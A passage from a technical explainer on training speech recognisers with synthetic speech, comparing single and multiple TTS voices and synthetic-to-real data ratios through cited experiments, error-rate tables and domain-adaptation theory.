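½(1 − *s*)(1 − *w*)² + ½ × 0.1 × *w*²

The minimum is at *w* = (1 − *s*) / (1 − *s* + 0.1).

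| Synthetic share | Learned weight | Squared error on real speech |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.91 | 0.008 |
| 50% | 0.83 | 0.028 |
| 90% | 0.50 | 0.250 |
| 99% | 0.09 | 0.826 |

The penalty is the same in every row, but the evidence against it shrinks as the share of real speech falls. At 90% synthetic speech, the recogniser makes only half the adjustment that real speech requires, even though no synthetic example was wrong. This makes recognition much worse for people who speak unusually fast or slowly, but doesn't affect those who speak at an average rate.

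Jain and colleagues' formula for regression with this kind of penalty contains both effects. One part grows with the difference between the right answers for the two datasets and disappears if the feature never varies in the synthetic data. The other part comes from the penalty and remains. Correcting wrong transcripts or the average pitch would therefore not restore a weight that has shrunk because the synthetic voice never varies.

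### Cues that work for only one voice

When the data lacks variety, training can also produce a model that relies on shortcuts, which are cues that don't hold for other people. If the synthetic voice has a 17.5-centimetre vocal tract, a network could identify a neutral vowel by its energy near 500 Hz, the lowest resonance, or by the fact that the second resonance is three times the first. Both cues work every time for this voice, but only the ratio works for a person with a 14-centimetre tract.

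Alharthi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Speech Synthesis by Training Recognizers on Synthetic Speech*, describe a simple case in which synthetic examples of two sounds form narrow, well-separated clusters, so a network can draw the boundary between them in many places without making an error. Suppose that some acoustic measurement averages 0 for one sound and 4 for the other. In real speech, the measurement for each sound follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, while the synthetic examples all lie within 0.5 of their sound's average. Any boundary from 0.5 to 3.5 separates the synthetic examples without error. If the two sounds are equally common in real speech, a boundary at 2 misclassifies 2.3% of them and a boundary at 0.5 misclassifies 15.4%.

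Real examples in the mix penalise a bad boundary, but only in proportion to their share. If a shortcut works on every synthetic example but fails on half of the real ones, and real examples make up a tenth of the total, it fails on 5% of the training data.

In *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?*, Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026) showed how bad a shortcut could be. They proved that a sufficiently flexible family of models always includes one that is nearly perfect on synthetic data and nearly always wrong on real examples outside the synthetic range, even if each real example has a very similar synthetic counterpart. To build such a model, they made synthetic copies of real photographs of big cats and bears. They then deliberately trained classifiers on the copies with correct labels and the originals with wrong ones. One classifier got 99.25% of real images wrong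 but no more than 0.5% of synthetic ones.

Ordinary training would almost certainly never produce that classifier. When Odunlami and colleagues trained 90 network designs on synthetic images alone, the designs that did better on synthetic images also tended to do better on real ones. They attribute this to the way neural networks learn, since the data alone don't rule out the bad solutions. The solution that training finds also depends on chance. In a simpler simulated task, they gradually moved the synthetic examples away from the real ones. At one intermediate distance, the best training runs were as accurate on real examples as any model could be, while the worst were no better than guessing.

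### Could a large network fit both?

One objection is that adding synthetic speech doesn't have to move the solution. If the transcripts are correct, no sound needs two different outputs, so a single function could be right for both real and synthetic speech. A network large enough to represent that function would have its real-data minimum and its synthetic-data minimum in the same place, and the displacement would be zero at any synthetic share.

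This claim is right about what a large network can represent. But if limited size were the main cause of the harm, larger networks should suffer less from it. In *SYNT++*, Hu, Armandpour and colleagues (2021) trained recognisers of two sizes on 960 hours of LibriSpeech audiobooks, with and without 960 hours of synthetic speech of the same sentences in many voices.

| Recogniser | Test speech | WER, real only | WER, real and synthetic |
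|---|---|---|---|
| 22 million parameters | Clean | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| 22 million parameters | Harder | 9.5% | 9.3% |
| 116 million parameters | Clean | 2.9% | 3.0% |
| 116 million parameters | Harder | 6.9% | 7.4% |

The synthetic speech helped the small recogniser and harmed the large one, which has five times as many parameters. The small recogniser's improvement on clean speech and the large one's decline on harder speech exceed the margin of error, but the other two changes don't. This may be because the large recogniser was already better, so extra examples helped it less while biased ones harmed it just as much. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and both recognisers are small by current standards.

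One reason may be that training stops before the network reaches the best solution it could represent. *Steering by Influence* (2026) notes that developers typically stop training large networks at parameters that are neither optimal nor stationary. In the speaking-rate example, if there is no penalty, *w* starts at zero, and each training step moves it by 0.01 times the slope of the mixed loss, then after 300 steps *w* reaches 0.95 on real speech alone but only 0.26 at a 90% synthetic share. Reaching 0.95 at that share takes about 3,000 steps, so a developer can avoid this particular loss by training ten times as long.

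Real and synthetic speech also pass through the same layers. In a recogniser built on a language model, Labrak and colleagues identified particular layers that distinguish synthetic speech from real speech. A network that can distinguish them could in principle process them differently and avoid the conflict. But the more separately it processes them, the less training on synthetic speech will improve its performance on real speech, which was the reason for adding synthetic speech.

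Some of the harm comes from batch normalisation, which many networks use to subtract a feature's average and divide by its standard deviation. During training, the software keeps running estimates of both, which it then uses on new recordings. Suppose a feature has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in real speech, and an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 in synthetic speech. In an even mix, the overall average is 1 and the standard deviation is about 1.27, so real speech has an average of −0.78 after normalisation instead of 0. At a 90% synthetic share, that average falls to about −2.2.

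Later layers can adapt to some of this, but probably not all. When Hu and colleagues kept separate statistics for real and synthetic speech and used only the real-speech statistics in testing, the large recogniser's WER fell from 3.0% to 2.7% on clean speech and from 7.4% to 6.7% on harder speech. Both reduced rates are slightly better than with real speech alone. The network was the same size, so a lack of capacity can't explain the original harm. Whisper and many other recent models use layer normalisation instead, which avoids this problem, but not the others, by calculating statistics separately for each recording.

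Finally, developers save copies of a network, or checkpoints, during training and choose among them by their accuracy on a validation set. Suppose one checkpoint has an error rate of 8% on real speech and 4% on synthetic speech, and another has 9% and 1%. If the validation set is nine-tenths synthetic, their overall error rates are 4.4% and 1.8%, so the developer picks the second, which is worse on real speech. Neither more capacity nor more synthetic validation data can help. As Odunlami and colleagues point out, no test on synthetic data can distinguish two models that differ only on real examples.

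### What the Ben-David bound guarantees

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived an upper limit on how badly a classifier can do after training on a weighted mix of two datasets. It applies to classifiers that choose between two answers. With real speech as the target and a weight of *s* on synthetic speech, the bound is

ε(ĥ) ≤ ε(h*) + 4C √((1 − *s*)²/β + *s*²/(1 − β)) + 2*s*(½D + E + λ)

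where

C = √((2*v* log(2(*m* + 1)) + 2 log(8/δ)) / *m*)

E = 4 √((2*v* log(2*m*′) + log(8/δ)) / *m*′)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ε(ĥ) | Real-data error of the classifier with the lowest weighted training error |
| ε(h*) | Lowest real-data error of any classifier in the same family |
| *m*, β | Number of labelled training examples, and the fraction of them that are real |
| *v* | Flexibility of the family: the most points it can label in every possible way |
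| δ | Probability that the bound fails |
| D | Estimated divergence: how differently two classifiers in the family can disagree on real and synthetic data |
| *m*′, E | Number of unlabelled examples of each kind used to estimate D, and the allowance for error in that estimate |
| λ | Lowest combined error of any single classifier on real and synthetic data |

The term with C acts as variance. It shrinks as the number of examples grows and is smallest when every example has the same weight. The last term acts as bias. It grows in proportion to *s*, and adding training examples doesn't reduce it.

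A small λ does not by itself guarantee low error on real speech. The objection about large networks implies that λ is close to zero, because one model can be right about both kinds of speech. But a more flexible family also contains more pairs of classifiers that agree on synthetic speech and disagree on real speech, which tends to make D larger.

For one set of values, once there are more than about 3,130 real examples, the bound is lowest with no data from the other source. Jain and colleagues found that well-weighted synthetic data always help a little. The results differ because the last term of the bound grows in proportion to *s*, while the squared bias in the averaging example grows with *s*², so a very small share adds almost no error in that example. The bound describes the worst case, so the actual error may be lower.

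The bound also can't predict an error rate. With 10,000 equally weighted examples, a flexibility of 1,601 and δ = 0.05, the term with C alone is about 7.1, but an error rate can't exceed 1. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that their own dataset of product reviews was much too small for the bound to give meaningful numbers. They used a simplified version, and the weights that minimised it also gave low error in practice. Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, tested existing bounds of this kind on neural networks for image classification and found that every one was too loose to guarantee anything.

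Developers can't calculate λ without labelled real data either, and if they had enough of it they might not need synthetic speech. The bound is only an upper limit, so it can't show that harm will occur, which speakers it will affect, or how many words a recogniser will get wrong. It is useful mainly because it shows how the best share depends on the amount of real data and the difference between the two sources.

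### Whether anyone has measured the displacement

For speech recognisers, the displacement is inferred from test errors. No published study appears to have measured how far one synthetic voice moves a recogniser's parameters and compared the result with the predicted displacement, −*s* H⁻¹∇L_syn(θ_r). In the closest work, *Task Arithmetic can Mitigate Synthetic-to-Real Gap in Automatic Speech Recognition*, Su, Farn and colleagues (2024) subtracted the weights of a recogniser fine-tuned on synthetic speech from those of one fine-tuned on real speech and used the difference as a correction. They didn't vary the synthetic share, isolate a single voice or test the formula.

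*On the Relevance of Phoneme Duration Variability of Synthesized Training Data* (2023) describes an earlier method that limits the loss of accuracy by penalising movement of a recogniser's weights away from their values after training on real speech. This gives some indirect support to the idea that movement away from θ_r causes the harm, but it doesn't show that the movement has the predicted size or direction.

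A direct test would be difficult. H has more than 13 quadrillion entries for the larger of Hu and colleagues' two recognisers, so researchers would have to approximate it. The distance between two sets of weights can also be misleading, because networks with very different weights can produce identical transcripts. To limit that problem, a researcher could start every run from the same trained recogniser, change only the synthetic share, and compare the resulting weights and real-speech loss with the predictions.

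## Experiments that compare one voice with many

To measure the effect of a single voice, researchers usually train one copy of a model on synthetic speech in one voice and another copy on many voices, all synthetic, then test both on real people's speech.

### The 2019 comparison at Google

Rosenberg and colleagues started with the 960 hours of LibriSpeech audiobooks and added a synthetic copy of every training sentence. After they filtered out the bad copies, slightly under half of the examples were synthetic. They tried three sources for each synthetic sentence's speaker embedding: the human recording of that sentence, another recording in the training set, and a random number generator. They also compared the multi-speaker TTS system with a better-sounding one that had a single voice.

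| Synthetic copy added | WER, clean speech | WER, harder speech |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.77% | 13.89% |
| Voice of the sentence's own reader | 4.84% | 14.75% |
| Voice from a random embedding | 4.92% | 14.91% |
| Voice sampled from the training readers | 4.58% | 13.78% |
| One high-quality voice | 13.55% | 24.84% |

The single voice made the recogniser this much worse even though the training set still included all 960 hours of real speech. A recogniser trained on only 100 hours of real speech did slightly better on clean speech, at 12.46%.

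Variety helped only when the TTS system could render it well. The random embeddings gave the most unusual voices, but the system had never trained on embeddings like them and its speech got worse. Only sampled voices improved the recogniser, by 0.19 points on clean speech and 0.11 on harder speech. Rosenberg and colleagues reported no repeat runs, so these small gains could be due to chance, but the damage from the single voice is far too large to be.

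It is less clear how much of the damage came from having one voice. The single-voice system used a different text-processing stage and a different vocoder, so its speech differed from the rest in other ways. The researchers had also tuned the recogniser's training settings for real LibriSpeech alone and kept them fixed, and other settings might have reduced the harm. They tried only one speaker as the single voice, and a different speaker might have done less harm.

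### Comparisons with better-matched synthesisers

A year earlier, another Google team ran a more closely matched comparison on a different task. In *Leveraging Weakly Supervised Data to Improve End-to-End Speech-to-Text Translation*, Jia, Johnson and colleagues (2018) trained a model to turn English speech directly into Spanish text. Their single-voice and multi-voice TTS systems used the same type of vocoder and the same sampling rate, and the team added noise and echo to both outputs in the same way. The multi-voice system used a new random voice for every sentence.

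They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures on a scale from 0 to 100 how closely a translation matches a human one. One test set had people reading sentences similar to the training text, and the other had natural conversation on different subjects.

| Training speech | BLEU, read speech | BLEU, conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 55.9 | 19.5 |
| Real and many synthetic voices | 59.5 | 22.7 |
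| Real and one synthetic voice | 59.5 | 19.5 |
| Many synthetic voices only | 53.9 | 20.8 |
| One synthetic voice only | 38.5 | 13.8 |

Without real speech in the training data, using one voice instead of many made results 15.4 points worse on read speech and 7.0 points worse on conversation. When half the data was real speech, adding the single voice helped as much as adding many voices on read speech, and neither helped nor hurt on conversation. Jia and colleagues suggest that the single voice's even prosody is a good match for people reading aloud.

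This result is much milder than Rosenberg and colleagues', probably in part because Jia and colleagues froze the layers that process the sound, so the synthetic speech couldn't change them. They had already trained these layers on a large amount of real speech. When they unfroze the layers and trained on synthetic speech alone, BLEU on read speech fell from 53.9 to 35.1, even with many voices.

The single-voice TTS system in that comparison also sounded more natural than the other one. Lee, Jeon and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Viability of Synthetic Audio Data for Audio-Based Dialogue State Tracking*, came closer to changing only the voices. Their model takes the audio of a conversation with a booking service and outputs the details of the request, such as "hotel area: north". They compared training it on SynthWOZ, which has 8,000 synthetic dialogues in ten voices, with training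 it on a single-voice version. For testing, ten people with various accents recorded 120 dialogues on headsets, phones and other microphones.

Lee and colleagues scored the output with F1, which combines the share of reported details that are right with the share of right details that the model reports. On human speech, the model trained on one voice scored 51.88 and the model trained on ten scored 61.99. The gap was nearly as large when they gave partial credit for answers that sound similar to the right one, so misspelt names weren't the only cause. On synthetic test speech, the two models scored within 0.1 of each other. This is fairly strong evidence that extra voices help a model trained entirely on synthetic speech, though the comparison again used only one choice of single voice.

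The choice of voice can matter as much as the number of voices. In *Harnessing Indirect Training Data for End-to-End Automatic Speech Translation*, Pino, Puzon and colleagues (2019) added 300,000 synthetic sentences to about 94,500 real ones to train an English-to-French speech translator. Without synthetic speech, the translator had a BLEU score of 13.1. One voice raised it to 13.4, and another voice from the same TTS system lowered it to 12.7. Five voices used in rotation gave 13.6, as did a single voice from a different TTS system. These differences are small and the researchers reported no repeat runs, so the experiment shows little benefit from variety.

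### One human voice fails too

Recordings of one real person can show whether training on a single voice causes problems even when the speech is not artificial. In *ASR data augmentation in low-resource settings using cross-lingual multi-speaker TTS*, Casanova, Shulby and colleagues (2022) trained a Portuguese recogniser on about 8 hours of one man's speech and a Russian one on about 15 hours of one woman's. Both recognisers started from a network already trained on 100,000 hours of unlabelled speech in 23 languages, including Portuguese but not Russian. The test recordings came from more than 1,200 volunteers in each language.

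| Training speech | WER, Portuguese | WER, Russian |
|---|---|---|
| One real speaker | 63.90% | 74.02% |
| One real speaker, plus converted and synthetic voices | 33.96% | 36.59% |
| One real speaker, plus recordings of over 100 others | 20.39% | 24.80% |

The recognisers trained on one person got most words wrong. To add variety without recruiting anyone, Casanova and colleagues converted each real recording into five voices from a pool of 1,248 English speakers, which changed how the speaker sounded but kept the words. They also synthesised new Portuguese and Russian sentences in the English speakers' voices. Together, these steps closed the gap between training on one speaker and training on many real speakers by 69% in Portuguese and 76% in Russian.

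A single voice can therefore be poor training material even when it is human. The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the voices, because the synthetic speech also added new sentences. The single speakers also recorded in far more uniform conditions than the volunteers. However, all three versions of the training included random noise, echo and pitch shifts of up to four semitones, so those distortions alone were not enough to make up for having one speaker.

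Recordings of a few real people can still train a model better than many synthetic voices. In *Using Speech Synthesis to Train End-to-End Spoken Language Understanding Models*, Lugosch, Meyer and colleagues (2019) trained a model to recognise spoken commands, such as requests to change the volume. The model got 94.9% of real people's commands right when trained on all 22 voices of an open-source TTS system, and 99.1% when trained on recordings of 77 real people. Recordings of three real people were enough to give higher accuracy than the 22 synthetic voices.

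### How many voices are enough

Lugosch and colleagues also added the synthetic voices one at a time. They ran every experiment five times with different random choices, including which voices to use, because some voices were much more useful than others. Accuracy rose steeply up to about 15 voices and very slowly after that. But each new voice read every command, so the training set grew along with the number of voices.

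For *Zero-Shot Voice Cloning for Synthetic Data Augmentation in Children's ASR*, researchers at Germany's Fraunhofer Institute cloned the voices of between 5 and 80 children and generated 16,000 utterances in total, however many voices they used. The voices came from a collection of recordings in which children tell stories from pictures. The researchers fine-tuned a small version of Whisper on the synthetic speech and tested it on real recordings from the same collection and from another, in which children talk to a science tutor.

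| Cloned voices | WER, storytelling | WER, science tutoring |
|---|---|---|
| None (not fine-tuned) | 19.8% | 22.2% |
| 5 | 17.4% | 22.6% |
| 10 | 17.9% | 22.8% |
| 20 | 17.7% | 21.4% |
| 40 | 17.0% | 20.8% |
| 80 | 17.0% | 21.3% |

On storytelling, five voices did almost as well as 80. Most of the benefit seems to have come from the sentences. When the researchers had the tutoring children's cloned voices read storytelling sentences, WER on real storytelling was 17.7%, close to the results in the table. When they had the storytelling children's voices read tutoring sentences, WER was 24.5%, worse than without fine-tuning.

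The number of voices mattered more on the tutoring recordings. Fine-tuning with 5 or 10 voices didn't help, while 40 voices lowered WER by 1.4 points compared with the original Whisper. The researchers conclude that the benefit levels off at about 40 voices. There is a small gap between the 95% confidence intervals for 5 and 40 voices, but the intervals only reflect which recordings happened to be in the test set. They don't include random variation between training runs, which appears to be considerable. Three runs in the paper with 80 voices and the same stated settings had WERs of 21.0%, 21.3% and 22.1% on the tutoring recordings. That spread is more than half the difference between 5 and 40 voices, so the benefit could easily level off at 20 or 80 voices instead.

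In *An Analysis of the Effectiveness of Synthetic Speech Data for ASR Fine-tuning*, Pulikodan, Basu and colleagues (2026) included a single-voice condition, which the previous study lacked. Their results are harder to reconcile with the idea that more voices are better. They fine-tuned the same version of Whisper on about 32 hours of synthetic Hindi, using between 1 and 10,000 cloned voices, and tested it on eight sets of real recordings.

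| Cloned voices | Average WER, all eight sets | Average WER without Common Voice |
|---|---|---|
| None (not fine-tuned) | 126.5% | 128.7% |
| 1 | 61.3% | 58.8% |
| 10 | 54.6% | 53.0% |
| 100 | 66.7% | 61.4% |
| 1,000 | 64.5% | 59.1% |
| 10,000 | 65.9% | 60.2% |

Ten voices gave the best results, and one voice did better than 100 or more. Much of one voice's advantage over 100 or more comes from Common Voice, a collection of volunteers' recordings, where the word error rate was 79.0% with one voice and over 100% with 100 or more. Without Common Voice, the results for one voice and 1,000 voices are about equal.

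Pulikodan and colleagues think extra voices stop helping because Whisper had already trained on so many speakers. This would explain a plateau but not a rise in errors. Errors may have risen because the clones varied in quality. The researchers cloned voices from a collection of spontaneous speech, and a larger sample probably includes more recordings that are hard to imitate. The paper reports one result for each number of voices, so the single voice may also have done well by chance.

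Even the single voice halved the error rate here. Without fine-tuning, Whisper made more errors than there were words in the transcripts, so any correctly labelled Hindi could improve it a lot. Rosenberg and colleagues' recogniser already got more than 95% of words right on clean speech, so its accuracy could fall much further.

Two other experiments found that adding voices helped at first. In *Recognizing Every Voice*, Joshi, George and colleagues (2025) cloned the voices of rural women who speak Bhojpuri, an Indian language with few transcribed recordings, using less than half a minute of speech from each. They kept the text and the total of 100 synthetic hours fixed. Recognition generally improved as the number of voices rose from 40 to 100, though it may have been levelling off. Zhou and colleagues trained a TTS system, rather than a recogniser, on synthetic speech. Its output did not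 become much more intelligible after about 50 voices, but it kept getting better at imitating a given speaker until about 500.

The number of voices needed therefore depends on the model's task, its earlier training, and how much the test speech differs from the training speech. The evidence for adding voices is strongest for going from one to about ten, and weak for going from hundreds to thousands.

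### The same sentence in several voices

With a fixed amount of speech, a developer can generate either many sentences, each in one voice, or fewer sentences, each in several voices. Repeating each sentence in several voices could discourage shortcuts, because recordings with the same transcript then differ mainly in voice.

The Fraunhofer researchers tested this with 80 cloned voices and a total of 8,000 utterances.

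| Voices per sentence | Approximate number of different sentences | WER, storytelling | WER, science tutoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,000 | 16.8% | 20.9% |
| 2 | 4,000 | 17.2% | 21.1% |
| 4 | 2,000 | 17.4% | 20.7% |
| 8 | 1,000 | 16.8% | 19.8% |
| 16 | 500 | 16.8% | 20.2% |
| 80 | 100 | 17.5% | 20.4% |

They conclude that hearing each sentence in several voices is what most helps a recogniser handle a different collection. That is a strong claim to base on a difference of 1.1 points between one and eight voices per sentence, which is no larger than the spread between their three runs with matching settings. More surprisingly, the number of sentences mattered little. A hundred sentences in 80 voices each worked about as well as 8,000 sentences in one voice each. Whisper had already learned English from a vast amount of other speech, so a recogniser trained from scratch would probably need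 far more sentences.

One of Rosenberg and colleagues' results is consistent with this. They made one set of synthetic copies in the original readers' voices and another in voices sampled from the same group of people. Only the sampled set, which usually gave the recogniser each sentence in a second voice, lowered the error rate.

In other studies, using more than about two voices per sentence has had little effect. Casanova and colleagues used more voices for each synthetic sentence and saw no significant improvement. *Replacing Human Audio with Synthetic Audio for On-device Unspoken Punctuation Prediction* (2020) describes a model that uses speech to predict punctuation. Its developers generated each sentence in two voices, chosen at random from 52, and found that using more than two didn't help.

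### Testing on the voice used in training

A developer may miss the effect of a single voice if the test recordings use that voice too. Maimon, Hassid and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Scaling Analysis of Interleaved Speech-Text Language Models* with speech language models, which predict how a recording continues, much as text models predict the next word. They trained one model on real speech from many people, another on synthetic stories in the voice of LJ Speech's reader, and a third on both.

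The models were tested on short stories with a right and a wrong ending, and each model's score was how often it gave the right ending a higher probability. The test was run once in the LJ Speech voice and once in four other synthetic voices.

| Training speech | Accuracy, LJ Speech voice | Accuracy, four other voices |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 72.15% | 78.93% |
| One synthetic voice only | 81.24% | 72.35% |
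| Both | 81.51% | 81.67% |

When tested in the LJ Speech voice, the model trained on that voice alone beat the model trained on real speech by 9 points, but in other voices it was more than 6 points behind. A developer who tested only in the LJ Speech voice would have picked the wrong model. On a harder version of the test, the single-voice model stayed ahead in the other voices too, but its lead shrank from 6.4 points in the LJ Speech voice to 2.2 in the others.

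None of these test voices was a real person's. On real recordings, the single-voice model had a prediction loss of 3.45, compared with 1.96 for the model trained on real speech. The model trained on both had a loss of 1.98, so adding the single voice to plenty of real speech barely raised the loss. It also improved the model's choice of endings in every voice, probably because the synthetic stories were simple and coherent. As in Jia and colleagues' experiment, a single voice worked poorly in place of real speech but reasonably well when added to it.

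### A task where less variety worked better

Software that detects synthetic speech seems to be an exception to the rule that variety helps. For *Less is More for Synthetic Speech Detection in the Wild*, Garg, Cai and colleagues (2025) built the ShiftySpeech benchmark to test detectors on unfamiliar languages, speakers, recording conditions and TTS systems. They made most of their synthetic speech by turning real recordings into spectrograms, then using a vocoder to turn the spectrograms back into sound. They measured performance by the equal error rate, the error rate when a detector is set to miss synthetic speech as often as it wrongly flags real speech.

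A detector trained on the output of one vocoder, HiFi-GAN, had an average error rate of 9.14%. Detectors trained on a mix of six vocoders had rates of 13.57% to 14.79%, even though most of the mixes included HiFi-GAN. But detectors trained on each of the other six vocoders alone had rates of 14.60% to 32.37%, and most did worse than any of the mixes.

Garg and colleagues kept the number of recordings fixed while increasing the number of speakers from one to ten, and repeated each step with five different sets of people. Going from one speaker to four reduced the detectors' errors on most of the test collections. On Japanese speech, for example, the error rate fell from 3.52% to 1.34%, and with ten speakers it was 1.36%. The detectors used a network that had already trained on 437,000 hours of speech in 128 languages, which may be why so few speakers were enough.

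Extra vocoders may have hurt detection because a detector has to find the traces of synthesis that a recogniser should ignore. Older vocoders leave obvious flaws in the sound. If their output is in the training set, a detector can lower its average loss by relying on those flaws, which newer vocoders don't have. Garg and colleagues suspect that this partly explains the result. HiFi-GAN's output was among the harder to detect, so a detector trained on it alone had to rely on subtler signs.

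## How the balance of synthetic and real speech changes test error

A developer who uses many voices still has to decide how much synthetic speech to use. Researchers often report a best ratio of synthetic to real speech, but the same ratio can describe quite different experiments.

### Replacing real speech or adding to it

Some experiments keep the total amount of training speech fixed, so every synthetic hour replaces a real one. DeRenzi and colleagues compared Hausa models trained on 500 hours of real speech, on 250 real and 250 synthetic hours, and on 100 real and 400 synthetic hours. These comparisons show how much recording a developer could avoid.

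Other experiments keep all the real speech and add synthetic speech to it, as a developer who already has the recordings could do. A few start with a very small real set, from a few sentences to an hour. Their results can be very different, because the choice of recordings matters most when there are so few.

In the banking-call experiments by Labrak and colleagues, training data that was 50% synthetic seemed to raise WER in one design and lower it in another. A recogniser trained on real calls alone had a WER of 8.68%. Training on half of the real calls and an equal amount of synthetic speech with room echo added gave 9.31%, while training on all the real calls and an equal amount of the same kind of synthetic speech gave 8.01%.

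An experiment that replaces real speech with synthetic speech can't show on its own that the synthetic speech does harm, because the loss of real speech may be the whole cause of any rise in word error rate. Researchers can check this by training another recogniser on only the remaining real speech, but Labrak and colleagues don't report that comparison.

### What determines the synthetic share

Repeats count toward the synthetic share, so researchers can change it without changing the set of recordings. Rossenbach, Zeineldeen and colleagues (2021) did this in *Comparing the Benefit of Synthetic Training Data for Various Automatic Speech Recognition Architectures*, using 100 hours of real LibriSpeech audiobooks and about 300 hours of synthetic speech. For each pass through the synthetic speech, they used the real recordings one, two or three times.

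| Uses of each real recording | Synthetic share | WER, clean speech | WER, harder speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| No synthetic speech | 0% | 8.2% | 22.6% |
| 1 | 75% | 6.3% | 22.4% |
| 2 | 60% | 6.0% | 21.1% |
| 3 | 50% | 6.1% | 20.7% |

On harder speech, the synthetic recordings barely helped at a 75% share but clearly helped at 50%. Each result with synthetic speech is an average over four TTS systems, which makes it more reliable than a single run.

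A stated synthetic share of 50% may not hold for the whole of training. Rossenbach and colleagues trained on real speech alone for about the first third of the run, then added the synthetic speech. Over the whole run, the model was trained on the real speech about 83 times and the synthetic speech about 19 times, so the synthetic share was about 40%.

The length of training also makes it hard to isolate the effect of the share of synthetic speech. Labrak and colleagues made five passes through every training set, so a set twice as large gave the recogniser twice as many updates. Rosenberg and colleagues fixed the number of updates at 200,000, so adding a synthetic copy of every sentence roughly halved how often the recogniser trained on each real recording.

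The share of synthetic speech in training can be set separately from the size of the synthetic collection, as Huang, Keren and colleagues (2023) did in *Text Generation with Speech Synthesis for ASR Data Augmentation*. When they increased the number of generated LibriSpeech-style sentences from 4.5 million to 29 million, word error rate fell only from 3.10% to 3.00% on clean speech and from 8.21% to 8.10% on harder speech.

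The mix of synthetic and real speech within each batch also affects test error. If the software draws each batch at random from a mixed collection, some batches will be almost entirely synthetic. In *SpeeChain*, Qi, Novitasari and colleagues (2023) compared random batches with batches that always had the same mix. The constant mix lowered WER on clean speech from 8.54% to 8.07% when there was twice as much synthetic speech as real speech, and from 11.39% to 10.22% when there was half as much.

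Qi and colleagues attribute this to steadier training steps. However, in the constant-mix runs they also gave the average real loss and the average synthetic loss equal weight, so the effective synthetic share was 50% in both cases. Random batches would presumably have given 67% and 33%. The improvement may therefore come partly from the weighting.

### Early results on audiobooks

In *Training Neural Speech Recognition Systems with Synthetic Speech Augmentation*, Li, Gadde and colleagues (2018) ran one of the first tests of different shares of synthetic speech in the training data. Their TTS system was trained on about 100 hours of audiobooks by three readers, who used different styles and accents for different characters. They made three synthetic versions of the 960-hour LibriSpeech training set, with slight distortions that mainly changed the speed. They controlled the share of synthetic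 speech by sampling.

| Synthetic share | WER, clean speech | WER, harder speech |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.10% | 16.21% |
| 50% | 4.66% | 15.47% |
| About 67% | 4.81% | 15.81% |
| 100% | 49.80% | 81.78% |

The collapse without real speech is far too large to be due to chance. The difference between the 50% and 67% shares is much less certain, because it is only 0.15 points on clean speech and the researchers report only one result for each share. The benefit of synthetic speech also depended on the recogniser. In a version with 24 layers instead of 34, a 50% share lowered WER on clean speech by only 0.15 points.

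A year later, Rosenberg and colleagues used a fixed 960 hours of synthetic speech in many voices and varied the amount of real speech. They also trained most of the recognisers without the synthetic speech, which shows how much it helped. The shares below are approximate because the researchers discarded some bad synthetic recordings.

| Real hours | Synthetic share | Clean speech, real only | Clean speech, real and synthetic | Harder speech, real only | Harder speech, real and synthetic |
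|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | – | 32.44% | – | 66.10% |
| 10 | 99% | Training failed | 16.91% | Training failed | 43.10% |
| 100 | 91% | 12.46% | 9.25% | 34.00% | 30.58% |
| 460 | 68% | 6.30% | 6.28% | 22.41% | 22.52% |
| 960 | 50% | 4.77% | 4.58% | 13.89% | 13.78% |

Ten hours of real speech, about 1% of the total, nearly halved the word error rate on clean speech. Synthetic speech helped a great deal when there were 100 hours of real speech, even though it made up 91% of the data, but it made almost no difference when there were 460 or more. A high share of synthetic speech is therefore not harmful in itself, at least with varied voices, if the alternative is to train on very little data.

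The test errors in the rows with 10 and 100 real hours are probably lower than they would be for a language with no other recordings. The TTS system was trained on LibriSpeech itself, so the synthetic speech carried some information from real recordings that those recognisers didn't use directly.

### Replacing real banking calls

Labrak and colleagues (2026) varied the share of synthetic speech in steps of 10%. They started from a recogniser trained on 38 hours of telephone calls on mixed subjects, which had a word error rate of 10.90% on banking calls. They then fine-tuned it on a total of about 54 hours of banking speech. Each speaker in each synthetic conversation had a different voice.

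| Synthetic share | WER, unprocessed synthetic speech | WER, room echo added |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.68% | 8.68% |
| 10% | 9.10% | 8.46% |
| 20% | 8.92% | 8.85% |
| 30% | 8.66% | 8.45% |
| 40% | 9.12% | 8.84% |
| 50% | 10.08% | 9.31% |
| 60% | 10.22% | 9.01% |
| 70% | 9.81% | 9.24% |
| 80% | 10.51% | 9.25% |
| 90% | 11.00% | 10.26% |

The overall pattern is believable. Replacing up to about a third of the calls with synthetic speech raised test error only a little, and replacing most of them raised it by one or two points. But the evidence is weak for the researchers' conclusion that 10–30% is the best range. With room echo, 10% and 30% synthetic speech beat real speech by just over 0.2 points, while 20% did slightly worse than real speech. There is no obvious reason why 20% should be worse than the shares on either side.

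The researchers used only one random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training, but they reported results for a half-synthetic, half-real mix with no other changes twice, which gives a rough measure of how much chance matters. In the replacement experiment, that mix had a WER of 10.08% without echo and 9.31% with it. In a later comparison of audio filters, the figures were 9.38% and 9.06%. If these are the same condition, as they appear to be, the result can vary by 0.25 to 0.7 points, which is more than the advantage of the 30% mix.

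Labrak and colleagues also kept the full synthetic set and varied the amount of real speech. With half the real calls and all the synthetic ones, WER was 8.28% with echo, compared with 9.31% for half of each, even though the synthetic share was 67% instead of 50%. In this experiment, replacing real calls does more damage than adding synthetic ones, so the table above isn't a reason to discard synthetic speech just to bring its share down to 30%.

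### One hour of real speech

In *When Synthetic Speech Is All You Have*, Kumar, Labrak and colleagues (2026) used the same banking calls and the same kind of synthetic speech with room echo. Before adaptation, their recogniser had trained only on audiobooks, and its WER on the calls was 66.44%. They adapted it mainly by reinforcement learning, which here rewards whole transcripts for having few errors. The table compares training on synthetic speech alone with training on the same amount plus one hour of real speech.

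| Synthetic hours | WER, synthetic only | WER, one real hour added | Benefit of the real hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.21% | 24.60% | 15.61 points |
| 5 | 33.82% | 24.20% | 9.62 points |
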